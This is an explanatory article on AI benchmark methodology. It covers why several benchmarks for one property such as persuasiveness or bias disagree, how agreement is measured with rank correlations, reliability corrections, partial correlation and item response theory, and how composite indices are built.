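# Merging or harmonising AI benchmarks that measure the same property

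## Why one property has several benchmarks, and what can be done about it

An AI benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and decide what to work on next, and outsiders such as investors and journalists use the scores to judge how good a system is. Most properties that people care about, such as reasoning, bias or persuasiveness, have more than one benchmark, and these may disagree. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness to a common set-up, ran them on the same fifteen language models, and found that seven different models came first across the nine tests.

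Someone who has to act on results like these can merge them, try to harmonise the tests, or leave them as they are. The sensible choice depends on why the tests disagree, which depends on how each benchmark turns a word like "persuasiveness" into a number.

### From a construct to a score

Persuasiveness is a construct, the term in psychology for the property a test is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs, which nobody can observe directly, from things anybody can count, such as the share of questions in a particular algebra textbook that a model answers correctly. A benchmark yields only a count of that sort, which people then interpret as evidence about the construct.

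*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark makers handle that step. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, all from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its items are short word problems. The model writes a brief answer to each, and the scoring rule gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. The model's score is the percentage it gets right. Producing that score involves several decisions, and two teams that both want to measure reasoning can differ on any of them.

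Benchmarks for the same property may define it differently. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the property being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the property had many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. Only about two benchmarks in five had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Most of the properties (61.2%) also combined several abilities, so each team could choose which ones to include. These percentages are rough, because reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

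Benchmarks for the same property can also differ in their choice of items. Any set of items is a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, and 12.3% of the benchmarks drew theirs only from readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A second test with harder arithmetic could rank the same models differently, even though both tests would be labelled "mathematical reasoning".

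Results can also depend on how a benchmark's items are put to the model. A harness (the software and settings used to run the benchmark) gives the model each item with instructions, and sometimes worked examples, and collects its answers. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a centrally run exam for language models, warns that rankings can shift with the format of the prompt or the order of the worked examples, and that in practice each team still uses its own settings. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that even a single benchmark may have several public leaderboards, often with different set-ups and scoring criteria. When Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the code of safety benchmarks in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, only 39% of the repositories ran without modification. Users have to patch the rest, each in their own way, and the patches may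 change the results.

Scoring rules differ too. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items, and 17.1% had a language model judge some of the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, shows how a scoring rule can reject valid answers. It uses automated tests to decide whether a repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular detail of the solution. One problem's tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and many valid repairs failed only because they didn't use it. The auditors picked hard cases, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, human graders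 on a rival benchmark would have accepted some of the rejected answers.

The last step is aggregation, which turns many item scores into one number. The mix of items alone can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two reasoning tests both contain algebra and logic puzzles. Model A gets 90% of the algebra and 50% of the logic right, while model B gets 70% and 80%. A leads by 82% to 72% on a test that is four-fifths algebra, but B leads by 78% to 58% on one that is four-fifths logic.

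Someone still has to interpret the score. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It takes far more evidence to conclude that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert than to conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Two benchmarks can seem to be competing measures of one property merely because their makers described narrow measurements with the same broad term.

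### Why the duplicates pile up

Researchers publish many new benchmarks. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 66,000 papers from six leading conferences since 2023. The model classified 6,181 of them, about one in eleven, as mainly contributing a new benchmark, dataset or test environment.

Vague definitions are part of the reason one property has several benchmarks. A team that finds the existing tests of harmlessness too narrow has a good reason to build another, and will usually still call it a test of harmlessness. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether a new benchmark tests a distinct capability or skills that older tests already cover extensively. Papers that introduce benchmarks do little to clarify this, since only 35.2% of those that Bean and colleagues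 reviewed compared the new benchmark with others of similar phenomena.

A saturated benchmark also creates demand for a harder one with the same purpose. A benchmark is saturated when the models under comparison score so alike that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues took 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each with the gap that measurement error alone could produce. By their index, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on their choice of settings. Under each alternative they tried, most benchmarks changed category, although the order from least to most saturated stayed much the same.

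Contamination has a similar effect. It occurs when a benchmark's items or answers end up in the data on which developers train their models, so that a good score may partly reflect memory. SWE-bench and its successors have had both problems, and faulty items as well. The original appeared in 2023, and many of its problems were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 that human experts had checked. By February 2026 the company had stopped reporting scores on it, because of the flawed scoring and because every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on that test's public problems have also climbed quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it in a similar way. So there are now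 three benchmarks with nearly the same name and purpose, all with published scores.

Different communities also use different benchmarks. Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent benchmarks from two public indices that track AI progress, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the reports that five AI developers publish with their models. Of these, 454 appeared in only one of the three sources, and just 3 appeared in all of them. The sampling rules explain some of this separation, since the conference papers had to date from 2023 or later and most papers never receive such recognition. But the pattern also appears within a single specialty. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counts 401 benchmarks across 152 papers on models for satellite and map data. More than a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular ones. Users cannot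 pick the best such model from published results because the models have not been tested on enough of the same benchmarks.

Finally, researchers can build a career much more easily by publishing new benchmarks than by merging old ones. This incentive is hard to measure, but the number of people who create benchmarks is consistent with it. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 1,800 researchers who have helped to create benchmarks, although a small group of technology firms and elite universities accounts for the largest share of the influential ones. Chu and colleagues counted 31 benchmarks on three safety topics within two years, 13 of them on hallucination (fabricated model output). How well a benchmark is maintained also does not seem to determine whether it survives. In the same study, citations rose with the prominence of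 a benchmark's authors and with code that ran straight away, but showed no link with standard measures of code quality.

### Three reasons why two tests disagree

Two benchmarks of the same property can rank models differently for three reasons, and a remedy for one does little for the others. The history above isn't enough to tell which reason applies in a particular case.

One reason is noise. A model that answers 80 out of 100 items correctly could easily have scored 76 or 84 on another 100 similar items, so models with close scores will swap places by luck. A benchmark's reliability is the extent to which it would rank models in the same order on a fresh sample of its own items. More items and repeated runs raise it. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed, so readers of many such papers can't judge how much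 noise there is.

Benchmarks for the same property can also disagree because they use different testing methods. Psychologists speak of a method effect when two sets of results resemble each other because the tests share a format or a scoring rule rather than a construct. Some models are better at multiple-choice questions, or at producing answers in a strict layout, and they will do well on any test that asks for these, whatever its subject. A multiple-choice test of bias and a test that grades free-form writing for bias may therefore disagree because each score partly measures how well the model handles the format. Adding more items in the same format will not fix this. Evaluators can instead put both tests into a common format where possible, or test the formatting skill separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and take it into account.

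The remaining possibility is that the tests measure different constructs. For example, one test of bias might check whether a model picks stereotyped answers in a quiz, while another checks whether its advice on a loan changes with the applicant's name. A model could pass the quiz and fail the loan test. Lengthening the tests would only make the disagreement more certain, and a common format would not remove it. It would help to give the two results different names, or at least to stop treating either one as the single measure of bias.

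In practice, all three usually apply at once, and it makes sense to check for noise first. If a benchmark ranks the same models differently on fresh items, its disagreement with another benchmark means little.

Psychologists look at patterns of correlation to address the harder question of whether two reliable tests measure the same construct. For benchmarks, the usual tool is rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. Benchmarks show convergence if those that claim to measure the same construct correlate strongly, and discrimination if they correlate less with benchmarks of other constructs. Both matter because stronger models tend to do better on most tests at once, along a single dimension known as general capability. Two reasoning tests may rank models almost identically, but if each agrees just as well with a spelling test,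 their agreement isn't evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

### Six responses

Researchers and users have six main ways of dealing with several benchmarks for one property:

- Average the results, with or without weights, into one number, a composite index.
- Place the benchmarks on one common scale by estimating a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that supposedly drives a model's results on all of them.
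- Convert scores on one test into scores on another, which is a form of linking, the general term for relating the scores of two tests.
- Run the different benchmarks under the same procedure, with one harness and one set of settings, so that differences in set-up no longer muddy the comparison.
- Choose or build one standard benchmark and have everybody report that.
- Keep the results apart and report each benchmark separately, under a name that fits what it tests.

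Averages, common scales and conversions are easiest to defend when the tests measure the same construct. A common procedure does not need that assumption and can even help to check it. A single standard ends the disagreement by stipulation, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports the argument that a dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks, while having several lets researchers pick the ones on which their own model happens to do well.

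The choice can have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the higher-risk class have significantly more obligations. If two benchmarks with the same label put a model in different classes, an auditor who averages their scores is assuming that they measure the same risk.

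## How agreement between benchmarks is measured

To check whether two benchmarks measure the same risk, an auditor can start by running both on the same models and comparing the rankings. The comparison is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the same two benchmarks can appear to agree well or badly depending on which models the auditor includes and how noisy each benchmark is.

### Comparing two rankings

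Benchmarks report scores in different units, so researchers usually compare how they rank the models. Spearman's rank correlation depends on how many places each model moves between the two rankings, while Kendall's depends on how many pairs of models change order. For both measures, 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and -1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose test X ranks five models A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and test Y ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's correlation uses the squared difference between each model's two ranks. A, B, D and E each move one place and C stays where it is, so the squares add up to 4. For n models without ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

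Kendall's correlation is instead calculated from pairs of models. Five models form ten pairs. The tests order eight of them the same way and disagree on two (A against B, and D against E). The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Both numbers are correct, but 0.8 sounds much better than 0.6. Both may be irrelevant to someone who only wants to pick the best model. Among the top three models, A, B and C, the tests agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's correlation is only 0.33, and a different model comes first on each test.

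Kendall's correlation also gives every pair the same weight, whether the two models are nearly tied or far apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared full benchmarks with small subsets of the same items. Very small subsets could correlate well overall with the full benchmark, mostly because they separated strong models from weak ones. But when two models were 2 points of accuracy apart on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, no ten-question subset picked the better one more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They suggest reporting the smallest gap between two models that a test ranks correctly at least 80% of the time.

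With more than two benchmarks, researchers can average the correlations of all the pairs or use Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In practice, even random rankings agree a little, so W is above 0. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, shuffled their rankings 20,000 times to measure how much agreement chance alone would produce. For eight tests and nine models, the shuffled rankings had an average W of 0.12 and 5% exceeded 0.23, so a W of 0.2 in a study of that size would not be good evidence that the tests agree.

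### BenchBench and the choices behind an agreement figure

Makers of a new benchmark often correlate models' scores on it with their scores on an established one. They may want to show that it captures a familiar ability, or that a cheaper version can replace an expensive one. Others hope for a low correlation, as evidence that their test covers something new. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had no common method for these comparisons and often made methodological choices arbitrarily. Using the scores of more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks, they varied these choices and found that the results changed. They also released BenchBench, a software package that standardises the comparison. A later version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

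The measured agreement depended heavily on the reference benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a conversation test that supposedly measures something similar. AlpacaEval 2's makers could have reported either figure. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new benchmark with an aggregate of all suitable references. To build the aggregate, they calculate each model's win rate on each benchmark, which is the share of other models it beats, and then average its win rates across the benchmarks.

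The number of models also affected the measured correlation. With the smallest sets, the standard deviation of the correlation across random selections of models approached 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were compared. BenchBench's guidelines call for at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of sizes and training methods.

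Agreement falls further when the models are closely matched. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on the same number of models picked at random. The top three models almost never came out in the same order on different benchmarks. Users mostly want to choose between the leading models, but a published correlation usually covers a much wider range. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for several group sizes, such as groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

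Measured agreement also depends on the correlation metric. Some researchers use Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves and so reflects the gaps between models. Across pairs of benchmarks, Kendall's rank correlation was about 0.2 lower than Pearson's, although the line that Perlitz and colleagues fitted to their data implies a gap nearer 0.1 for pairs that agree strongly. Earlier papers nevertheless applied the same cut-off, such as 0.8, to both rank and score correlations. Perlitz and colleagues propose replacing fixed cut-offs with a comparison to the correlations of many benchmarks with the same reference. A new benchmark counts as agreeing if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average of those correlations.

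Together, the recommendations on references, models and metric cut the standard deviation of agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. Of the individual changes, choosing the models well helped most, reducing it to 0.20, while the aggregate reference and the data-driven threshold each reduced it to 0.23. Some of the improvement is expected from averaging over more references and models. The lower variation makes figures from different papers easier to compare, but two poor tests can still have a stable correlation. A weakness of the threshold is that, if the correlations followed a bell curve, about five in six benchmarks would pass, however badly benchmarks agreed in general.

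Later studies have followed parts of this advice. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared persuasion tests using fifteen models, and they cite the advice to use at least ten models and include both weak and strong ones. They also compared each test with the average ranking of the others, and calculated agreement separately for their five frontier models. However, they kept a conventional cut-off of 0.7. Fifteen models is still a small sample. They estimate that with this many models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, so two unrelated tests could easily show a correlation of 0.3 or -0.3.

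Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and likewise compared each test with whole groups of others. Models from one developer's family tend to score alike, so the 53 models provide less independent evidence than 53 unrelated models would. Desai and colleagues therefore resampled whole families when they calculated the uncertainty of their correlations, a precaution that BenchBench's guidelines lack.

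### Correcting for noise

A low correlation between two benchmarks may only mean that one of them is noisy. BenchBench uses published scores as they are, and Perlitz and colleagues say reliability is the main thing future versions of the method should include.

Evaluators usually estimate a benchmark's reliability by dividing its items at random into two halves, ranking the models on each half, and correlating the rankings. A half-length test is noisier than the full one, so they adjust the result with the Spearman-Brown formula, which turns a correlation r between the halves into 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.43 gives a reliability of 0.60 for the whole test. A single split can give an unusually high or low correlation by chance, so Dementaviciute and colleagues used 100 random splits for each test.

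Noise in either benchmark pulls the correlation between them towards zero. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would have been without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose two invented tests of reasoning correlate at 0.45 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The product of the reliabilities is 0.30 and its square root is 0.55, so the corrected correlation is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. Most of the apparent disagreement between the tests was noise. The square root is also the highest correlation that tests this noisy could be expected to show, so a researcher who required 0.7 would have rejected the pair no matter what the tests measured.

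The correction can also rule out noise as the main cause of a low correlation. The persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues found reliable had an average correlation of 0.25, and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29.

When reliability is close to zero, the formula stops working. If both tests have a reliability of 0.1, the correction multiplies the observed correlation by ten, so 0.05 becomes 0.5 and 0.15 becomes 1.5, which is impossible for a correlation. Small errors in reliabilities this low also greatly change the result. If the true values were 0.2, the multiplier would be five.

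Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests, with 12 to 40 items each, on ten frontier models. The highest reliability was 0.57, and several were near zero. The two halves of one test, Discrim-Eval, ranked the models in roughly opposite orders (a correlation of -0.49), and the Spearman-Brown formula magnified this to a reliability of -1.89, which is outside the range of any correlation. Guey and colleagues treat every negative reliability as a sign that the test contains no usable information about the ranking. Spearman's correction does not work with negative reliabilities. If one is negative, the formula takes the square root of a negative number, and if both are, it returns a normal-looking result that means nothing.

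Dementaviciute and colleagues apply the correction more carefully. They relied mainly on tests with a reliability of at least 0.80, used the lower end of each reliability's confidence interval, and capped the corrected correlation at 1. Lower reliabilities make the correction larger, so their result is an upper bound on how well the tests could agree. If that bound is still low, noise is a poor explanation for the weak agreement.

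Evaluators can also use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how many items an unreliable test needs. One of the bias tests, Marked Personas, had 40 items and a reliability of 0.39, and Guey and colleagues calculate that it would need about 248 items to reach 0.8 on the same models. Evaluators can instead raise reliability by comparing models that differ more. Adding six weaker models to the original ten raised the reliability of Marked Personas to 0.71 with no new items. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a benchmark used with a particular set of models, and a test that reliably separates small models from large ones may be useless for choosing between two of the best.

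Split-half reliability does not detect errors that affect both halves equally. If every question in a test has the same misleading instruction, scores on the two halves will still agree closely.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Even with noise controlled, two benchmarks can correlate highly because they share a format rather than a construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to separate the two effects. A researcher measures at least two constructs, each with at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table.

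The table below does this with invented numbers for reasoning and bias. Each construct has a multiple-choice test and a free-writing test graded by another language model. Higher scores are better throughout, so a high bias score means little bias.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Reasoning, free writing | Bias, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
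| Bias, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, free writing | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.88) | |
| Bias, free writing | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the diagonal shows these instead of each test's correlation with itself, which would always be 1.

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.60 despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergence. The two bias tests correlate at only 0.30. They may still have a little in common, since tests that share neither construct nor format correlate at 0.20 and 0.15. But the multiple-choice bias test correlates at 0.55 with the multiple-choice reasoning test, and the free-writing bias test correlates at 0.50 with the free-writing reasoning test. Each bias test therefore ranks models more like the reasoning test in its own format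 than like the other bias test, which is a method effect. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice results could not detect it.

Even the reasoning tests pass only narrowly, by 0.60 to 0.55. With fifteen models, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Real benchmarks rarely fill such a table, because their makers work separately and nobody plans for every construct to be tested in every format. Desai and colleagues adapted the idea by labelling each benchmark with a construct and comparing the average correlation of pairs that share a label with that of pairs that don't. They looked for method effects with a regression that predicts how well two benchmarks agree from whether they share a construct and whether they share a scoring format.

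The regression is a weaker tool than a complete table because construct and format tend to go together. If most refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge and most reasoning benchmarks use exact matching, statistics can't fully separate the effects of construct and format. In the regression by Desai and colleagues, sharing a construct had a positive effect (0.14) when they distinguished three formats, but a slightly negative one (-0.06) when they distinguished only between judged tests and all others. An evaluator building a new test could avoid this problem by writing the same items in two formats.

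### Removing general capability

Two tests can also agree because both track general capability. Partial correlation estimates how much agreement would remain among models of equal capability. It needs a capability score for each model and three correlations. Let r be the correlation between the two tests, and let a and b be each test's correlation with the capability score. The partial correlation is then

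(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Suppose two hypothetical reasoning tests correlate at 0.70. If each correlates at 0.80 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so nearly all their agreement comes from capability. If each correlates at only 0.40 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.16)/0.84, or about 0.64, so the tests must share something else, which could be reasoning or a format.

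Dementaviciute and colleagues calculated a capability score by averaging results on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. After they removed the effect of this score from the reliable persuasion rankings, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Removing the effect of any variable from so few rankings changes the correlations somewhat, so they repeated the calculation with 2,000 random orderings of the models in place of the capability score. Random orderings seldom produced such a large drop (p = 0.01). Some individual correlations changed more than the average, in both directions. The correlation for one pair of tests fell from 0.56 to about zero. For another pair it rose from -0.11 to 0.39, because one of the tests gave capable models low scores, which had hidden what the two tests had in common.

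Another option is to derive the capability score from the benchmarks themselves, as the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in their results. Desai and colleagues suggest this for future work. Their own comparisons between constructs don't control for general capability, which makes it harder to tell what else their capability benchmarks have in common.

A low partial correlation, after controlling for capability, is easier to interpret for bias than for reasoning. Few people would define freedom from bias as doing well on exams, so controlling for capability removes a confounder. But reasoning may be a large part of general capability, in which case controlling for capability also removes much of what the reasoning tests were supposed to measure. Error in the capability score can instead make the partial correlation too high. A score based on a few hundred questions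 measures capability imperfectly, so some of the correlation due to capability remains and can be mistaken for evidence of a shared construct.

### One ability or two?

Rankings reduce all of a model's answers to a position in a list. Item response theory can use the additional information in the individual answers. In the theory's simplest form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. Researchers estimate both from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

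Desai and colleagues used this to check whether explaining the answers to two benchmarks takes one latent ability or two. For each pair, they cut the longer benchmark to the length of the shorter one, pooled the items, and hid a fifth of the answers. They fitted the remaining answers twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and used each version to predict the hidden answers. Hiding some answers is essential because the two-ability version can always fit the visible ones at least as well, even when the extra ability is only fitting noise.

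They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. If adding the second ability barely raises this score, one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two do. The gain averaged 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks. It was largest, at 0.062, for pairs made up of a refusal test, which rewards models for declining harmful requests, and an over-refusal test, which penalises them for declining harmless ones.

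The two sorts of test may still have something in common despite that large gain. A cautious model declines more of everything, so it does well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests. In the version with a single ability, more ability always helps on both tests, so that version cannot represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. If the scores of one test were reversed, a single trait of caution might predict both quite well. Desai and colleagues reversed some privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason before comparing them with capability tests.

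With enough data, the method can also detect differences too small to matter. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies it within one benchmark, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with one ability for science and technical subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, yet the version with both was better at predicting about 700,000 hidden answers, by roughly eight times the standard error of the difference. However, averaged over those answers, the probability it gave the actual outcome was only about 0.03% higher in relative terms, so the two can be treated as one ability for most purposes. Researchers should report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.

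*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates a separate ability for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks, then looks for common factors among those abilities. This method assumes that no item measures two abilities. A question about a harmful topic that also tests truthfulness would break the assumption, because the estimated ability would blend the two. In this case, a joint analysis of all the items, which allows such mixtures, led to the same conclusions.

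### Overlap in content

All these methods use models' results. An evaluator can also read the items to see whether two benchmarks cover the same content. It helps to check both results and content, because two benchmarks may overlap in content without ranking models the same way, or the reverse.

Reading tens of thousands of items is slow, so *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for relevant items in about five seconds. A user describes a skill or task in ordinary words, such as "organic chemistry". Because a short description rarely resembles a test item, a language model writes three example questions for it in different formats. The tool converts these questions into vectors (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) and retrieves the nearest of about 70,000 benchmark items.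 A language model then discards the obviously irrelevant ones.

When Diddee and colleagues searched for items about writing functions in Python, a language model judged 87% of the retrieved items relevant, but for the programming language Go it judged only 10% relevant. A high score for "coding" on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of ability in Go. In a separate check, ten practitioners judged retrieved items and agreed with one another only slightly to moderately, so small differences in coverage aren't meaningful, but the gap between Python and Go is large.

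To test convergence, Diddee and colleagues took tasks with a dedicated benchmark and ranked eight models twice, once on that benchmark and once on the items their tool had retrieved for the same task. They only used tasks for which human judges had found the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average. A small set of items gives a noisy ranking, so they also measured how well random samples of the dedicated benchmark, each the same size as the retrieved set, reproduced the full benchmark's ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation and counted any loss of agreement beyond that of the random samples as divergence.

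Model rankings differed little for some tasks and partly reversed for others. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on retrieved items about the same religion. When Diddee and colleagues read the items behind such reversals, they found differences in format, scoring and what counted as the skill. Under "solving puzzles", for example, models had to count coloured objects on a desk in one benchmark, while another included a request for help from someone new to crosswords.

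With eight models, fewer than BenchBench's minimum, the individual correlations are unstable. Some matches were also loose. The retrieved items on Hinduism came from HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, which probably requires little knowledge of the religion. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that two good tests of one skill conflict, and better evidence that a shared topic is a poor guide to whether two tests measure the same thing.

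### What high agreement cannot show

If two benchmarks agree closely on a wide range of models, a user can reasonably run only the cheaper one. Perlitz and colleagues accept this use, but warn that the agreement does not show that the benchmarks measure the same quality, since general capability alone can produce the correlation.

Two tests can also agree because they share a flaw. Suppose two tests of persuasiveness use the same language model as judge, and it gives longer answers higher scores. Both tests will rank the models that write the longest answers first. Each will look reliable because the bias affects every item, and correcting for noise will leave their agreement unchanged or raise it. Controlling for general capability won't help much either, unless more capable models write longer answers. Leaked questions can have the same effect if one developer's models were trained on items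 from both tests.

Changing the suspect part can expose some of these flaws. Dementaviciute and colleagues had a second language model rescore three of their persuasion tests. The ranking hardly changed on two of them (correlations of at least 0.97), but on the third the correlation was only 0.73, so the choice of judge had clearly affected the result. However, a second judge may have the same biases as the first. For one test they could also compare the original judge with 211 human verdicts, and it agreed with 77% of them.

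## Combining benchmarks by averaging scores or rankings

The simplest way to combine several benchmarks of one property is to average their results into a composite index. A company choosing one model for its helpdesk has to weigh a good result on one test against a poor result on another. If it uses an index with published weights, it can at least see how someone else weighed them.

Averaging also reduces noise, because luck that helps a model on one test usually doesn't help it on the next. An extended version of the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k tests that correlate with one another at r on average:

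reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If eight tests have an average correlation of only 0.25 with each other, an index built from them would correlate at about 0.73 (2/2.75) with an index built from eight more tests of the same kind. That correlation could come from general capability or from a shared format.

A third argument is that no single test covers a broad construct. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, recommends composites for concepts with several dimensions, such as a country's competitiveness. On this view, each test measures a different part of the construct, so the tests need not correlate. But the weights then help define the construct, whereas they would matter much less if every test were a noisy measurement of the same thing.

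Statisticians who compare countries have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single index. The handbook describes a camp of "non-aggregators", who would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, mainly because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary. It doesn't try to settle the dispute, but it sets out ten steps for building an index and advises documenting each one.

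### From separate tests to an index

The first steps are to define the property being measured and choose tests that cover it. Overlap between tests can skew an average, because five similar coding tests in an index of ten give coding half the weight. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses the results of 16 AI systems on 5,896 tasks from more than 50 benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. A single dimension explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores, but only 32.0% of the variation in results on individual tasks. Part of that difference is expected because averaging over tasks removes noise. For 17 of 54 benchmarks, a system's results on other benchmarks' tasks predicted its result on a task better than its results on the rest of the same benchmark did. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 systems, but they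 suggest that the number of benchmarks in an index is a poor guide to how much it covers.

Items within a benchmark can also overlap, and a plain average counts ten near-copies of a question as ten independent pieces of evidence. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that a model's results on related prompts tend to be correlated, and that accounting for these correlations can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

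If a developer doesn't report a model's score on a hard test, the model's average goes up. To deal with gaps like this, an index maker can run every model on every test, leave out models with incomplete results, or estimate the missing scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index and ONEBench don't need a complete table because they fit a statistical model to whatever results exist.

Normalisation then puts the scores in comparable units. One common method, min-max, gives the lowest score on a test 0 and the highest 1. If those two scores come from the models being compared, a model that comes last on every test can change which model ranks first. For example, model A scores 90 and 20 on two tests, model B scores 80 and 28, and a third model comes last on both. If the third model scores 70 and 0, A gets 1 and 0.71, B gets 0.5 and 1, and A has the higher average, 0.86 to 0.75. If it scores 0 and 18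 instead, A gets 1 and 0.2, B gets 0.89 and 1, and B has the higher average, 0.94 to 0.60. The handbook warns in general terms that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks".

Another method, standardisation, subtracts the average score on each test and divides by the standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread. This is fairer to tests with a narrow range of scores, but on a saturated benchmark, where models may differ by a point or less and mostly by chance, it gives those differences as much weight as real ones on other tests.

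The maker also has to choose a weight for each test, and weighting them equally is still a choice. A test's weight can differ a lot from its influence on the ranking. If all models score between 88 and 90 on a test, it can have little effect on a ranking by average raw score, even if its weight is large.

A robustness check repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. With equal weights on the raw scores, model A averages 55 and model B averages 54. A scores 10 points higher on the first test and 8 points lower on the second, so the two tie when the first test has 8/18 (about 44%) of the weight, and B leads below that. Anyone who would accept a weight of 40% as readily as 50% should treat the two models as tied.

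### HELM and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

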